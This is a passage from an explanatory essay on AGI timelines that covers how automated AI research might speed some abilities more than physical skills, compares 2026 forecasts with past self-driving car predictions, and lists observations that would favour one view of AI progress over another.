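Progress might not keep accelerating even after full automation. *Updates from METR report* (Davidson, 2026) describes a loop in which better models supply more research labour, which adds to the total research effort that produces better models. The loop speeds up only if each stage is strong enough. Davidson thinks Anthropic's experience already rules out the strictest view, that extra labour is nearly useless without extra compute, but a shortage of compute could still slow the loop later.

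Research automation could give the three abilities in the example a common cause. Suppose AI has a 50% chance of automating AI research by 2029. If it does, each ability has an 80% chance of arriving by 2032, and if it doesn't, each has a 20% chance. Each ability's overall chance is still 50%, but the chance of having all three is now 0.5 × 0.8³ + 0.5 × 0.2³, or 26%, about twice the 12.5% for independent abilities.

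### What faster research would not speed up

That calculation assumes that automated research helps manual skill as much as it helps reasoning. Tadepalli notes that people who expect AGI to take a long time usually dispute this. They think the step from automated AI research to expert ability in everything else depends on data from outside AI research. METR's assessment contains no evidence about that step. If the chance of achieving manual skill were 50% whether or not research is automated, the chance of having all three abilities by 2032 would be 17%.

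Amdahl's law shows how large the remaining delay could be. Suppose robot hands need another 15 years of work at the present pace, and half of that time goes into building hardware, recording data and testing. If AI made the other half, the thinking, ten times faster, the work would still take more than eight years. Speeding up the thinking alone could never bring the total below seven and a half years.

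However, spending more money can speed up some physical work. With about 650 cars, a company could finish 14 million miles of test driving in a month. AI researchers might also find training methods that need far less data, or build simulations good enough to replace some real-world data. Work that has to be done in sequence is harder to speed up. A fingertip sensor has to wear out before anyone learns how long it lasts, and the redesigned version then has to go through the same test.

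So research automation would probably make cognitive abilities arrive closer together and physical ones lag further behind, at least at first. An AI that meets Hendrycks and colleagues' ten-domain definition of AGI could then arrive several years before one that can build Barnett's model car.

### Forecasts made in 2026

The most aggressive detailed forecast comes from the AI Futures Project. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) predict that a "superhuman AI researcher" will probably arrive in 2027, at which point a company would rather lose all its human researchers than stop using AI. They also give a 35–65% chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work will arrive before 2028. Both forecasts assume that nobody deliberately slows development by much.

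METR's assessment was the main reason for the update. Lifland and colleagues take it to mean that AI now speeds up progress by a factor of 1.7. Several simple extrapolations, such as one of the share of research tasks that Anthropic has automated, then give dates between mid-2027 and mid-2028. Their fuller model gives February 2027 when they keep only the simulated futures that match this speed-up. But less than three months earlier, even the most aggressive version of that model had put the chance of such a speed-up by November below 4%. Giving so low a probability may mean that the model's structure is wrong, not just its settings, and Lifland and colleagues discuss possible errors of both kinds.

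The AI Futures Project has revised its forecasts in both directions. In February, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) found in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* that measurable progress had been only about 65% as fast as their scenario predicted, and in July they raised that estimate to about 75%. By July, Daniel Kokotajlo had also moved his median date for fully automated programming from late 2029 to mid-2028, in the AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026).

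These forecasts combine the single-trajectory view with the automation of AI research. They assume that expert ability in law, medicine or management lies further along the same path as AI research, so faster research will soon reach it. Correlations between test scores give this assumption some support for cognitive work. The forecasts don't cover physical work, so they would not be refuted if household robots failed to appear by 2028.

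In February 2025, the median Metaculus forecast for Barnett's question was April 2030, with a quarter of the probability before October 2026 and a quarter after April 2038. By October 2025 the median was October 2033. In March 2026 the combined estimate was September 2032, according to a copy of the page saved by Longterm Wiki. A separate Metaculus question about a "weakly general" AI, which requires no robot, stood at August 2027 in October 2025. The six-year gap between the two October 2025 forecasts fits the layered view, though the weaker question also has an easier conversation test.

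The September 2032 estimate predates GPT-6 Astra, the experiments in which it controlled robots, and METR's visit to Anthropic, so forecasters may have changed it since. Metaculus combines the forecasts of about 1,800 people, who may disagree about how AI progresses. But because the question requires AI to pass every test, they all have to forecast when it will pass the last one.

Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan give no date for AGI. They expect AI's abilities to keep improving quickly and take the automation of AI research seriously, but they think the pace of social change will depend more on how people and organisations change than on what AI can do. This is a layered view in which some of the layers lie outside the AI system. In their example, AI may speed up drug discovery, but patients won't benefit much sooner unless clinical trials also become faster. They want researchers to ask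 which parts of a trial could change, instead of treating its length as fixed.

| Forecast | Target | Physical skill required? | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lifland and colleagues, November 2026 | AI that replaces all human AI researchers | No | Probably in 2027 |
| Lifland and colleagues, November 2026 | AI that can automate all white-collar work | No | 35–65% before 2028 |
| Metaculus, March 2026 | One system that passes all of Barnett's tests | Yes | September 2032 |
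| Kapoor and colleagues, November 2026 | Large changes in society | In some sectors | No date |

Much of the apparent disagreement arises because the forecasts are about different things. Forecasts of AI that does white-collar work in 2027, a robot that assembles a model car in 2032 and a slow transformation of hospitals could all come true. Other forecasters also moved their dates after METR's assessment. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Quickly, There's No Time*, reports that the podcast host Dwarkesh Patel now expects superintelligence, meaning AI far beyond human ability, by 2030.

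### Earlier forecasts for self-driving cars

Self-driving cars show how such forecasts can go wrong. In September 2012 Google's co-founder Sergey Brin said ordinary people would be able to experience them within five years. In August 2016 Ford promised a car without a steering wheel for taxi services in 2021. Two months later Tesla's chief executive, Elon Musk, said a Tesla would drive itself from Los Angeles to New York by the end of 2017. In 2019 he predicted more than a million robotaxis in 2020. The coast-to-coast drive did not take place by the deadline, and Ford shut down its self-driving venture in 2022.

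The companies published no models to support these dates, but they could extrapolate from plenty of rapid progress. In a 2004 desert race held by DARPA, the US defence research agency, the best vehicle covered about 7 miles of a 142-mile course. In the next race, 19 months later, five vehicles finished a 132-mile course. Image recognition then improved sharply around 2012.

Reliability figures also improved quickly for a while. California requires companies to report how often a human driver has to take over from the software. For Google's cars, later Waymo's, the rate fell from 0.80 times per thousand miles in 2015 to 0.20 in 2016. At that pace, it would have reached one per million miles in about four years. But in 2017 it fell only to 0.18, and at that pace reaching the same rate would take more than 50 years. The figure also depended on where the companies chose to test, so neither extrapolation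 was very reliable.

Most of these forecasts about self-driving cars failed because they judged the whole task by a demonstration or by average performance, although driving also includes rare situations such as closed lanes and school buses. Once cameras and networks could recognise most objects, the main obstacles became predicting what people would do and proving that the car was safe. Companies then had to buy vehicles and win approval one city at a time. Brooks notes that even good software can take decades to spread, as the Unix operating system did after 1969, and that systems involving hardware take longer.

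Brin's forecast was more accurate than its reputation suggests. In late 2017, five years after the remark, Waymo began running cars near Phoenix with nobody in the driver's seat, and in 2020 it opened driverless rides to the public there. The forecast was roughly right about when the first driverless cars would arrive, but many years too early about when ordinary people would ride in them. People who concluded from the missed dates that driverless taxis would never work were also wrong.

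The closest parallel in AGI forecasting is extending a 50% time horizon on software tasks to jobs that require near-perfect reliability. The parallel isn't exact, because the self-driving cars of 2016 had no general-purpose model that could recognise and reason about a strange situation. If such models now make rare situations easier to handle, robots could go from demonstration to service faster than cars did.

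### Observations that should change a forecast

An observation should change a forecaster's confidence in the two views only if it is more likely under one than the other. If a forecaster considers the views equally likely, a result that has a 60% chance under the single-trajectory view and a 20% chance under the layered view should raise the probability of the single-trajectory view to 75%. A result that is equally likely under both should change nothing, however impressive it is. An AI proof of another famous theorem is one such result, because both views imply that AI will keep improving at mathematics.

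| What to watch | Favours the single-trajectory view | Favours the layered view |
|---|---|---|
| New general-purpose models on an unchanged robot | Better at plugs, bottle caps and walking, with no added robot data | Better only at instructions and simple picking and placing |
| Demonstrations needed for a new robot task | Fewer with each general-purpose model | About the same until the robot data improve |
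| Distance between failures for self-driving cars | Starts doubling much faster as general-purpose models improve | Keeps doubling about every 20 months |
| Work without checkable answers | Improves at the same rate as mathematics and code | Falls further behind |
| Robotics after AI research speeds up | Speeds up within a year or so, with little new data | Speeds up only after new hardware or data arrive |

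The last row is also relevant to research automation. If progress in robotics sped up soon after AI research did, separate bottlenecks would matter much less for forecasts, even if they were real. A forecaster would have to check whether increased funding for robotics companies explained the speedup instead.

Several of these observations could differ by ability. For example, general-purpose models might make cars much better at interpreting unusual scenes without improving robot hands. In that case, a forecaster should estimate separately how much general progress helps each ability that the chosen definition requires, instead of assigning one probability to "the single-trajectory view".
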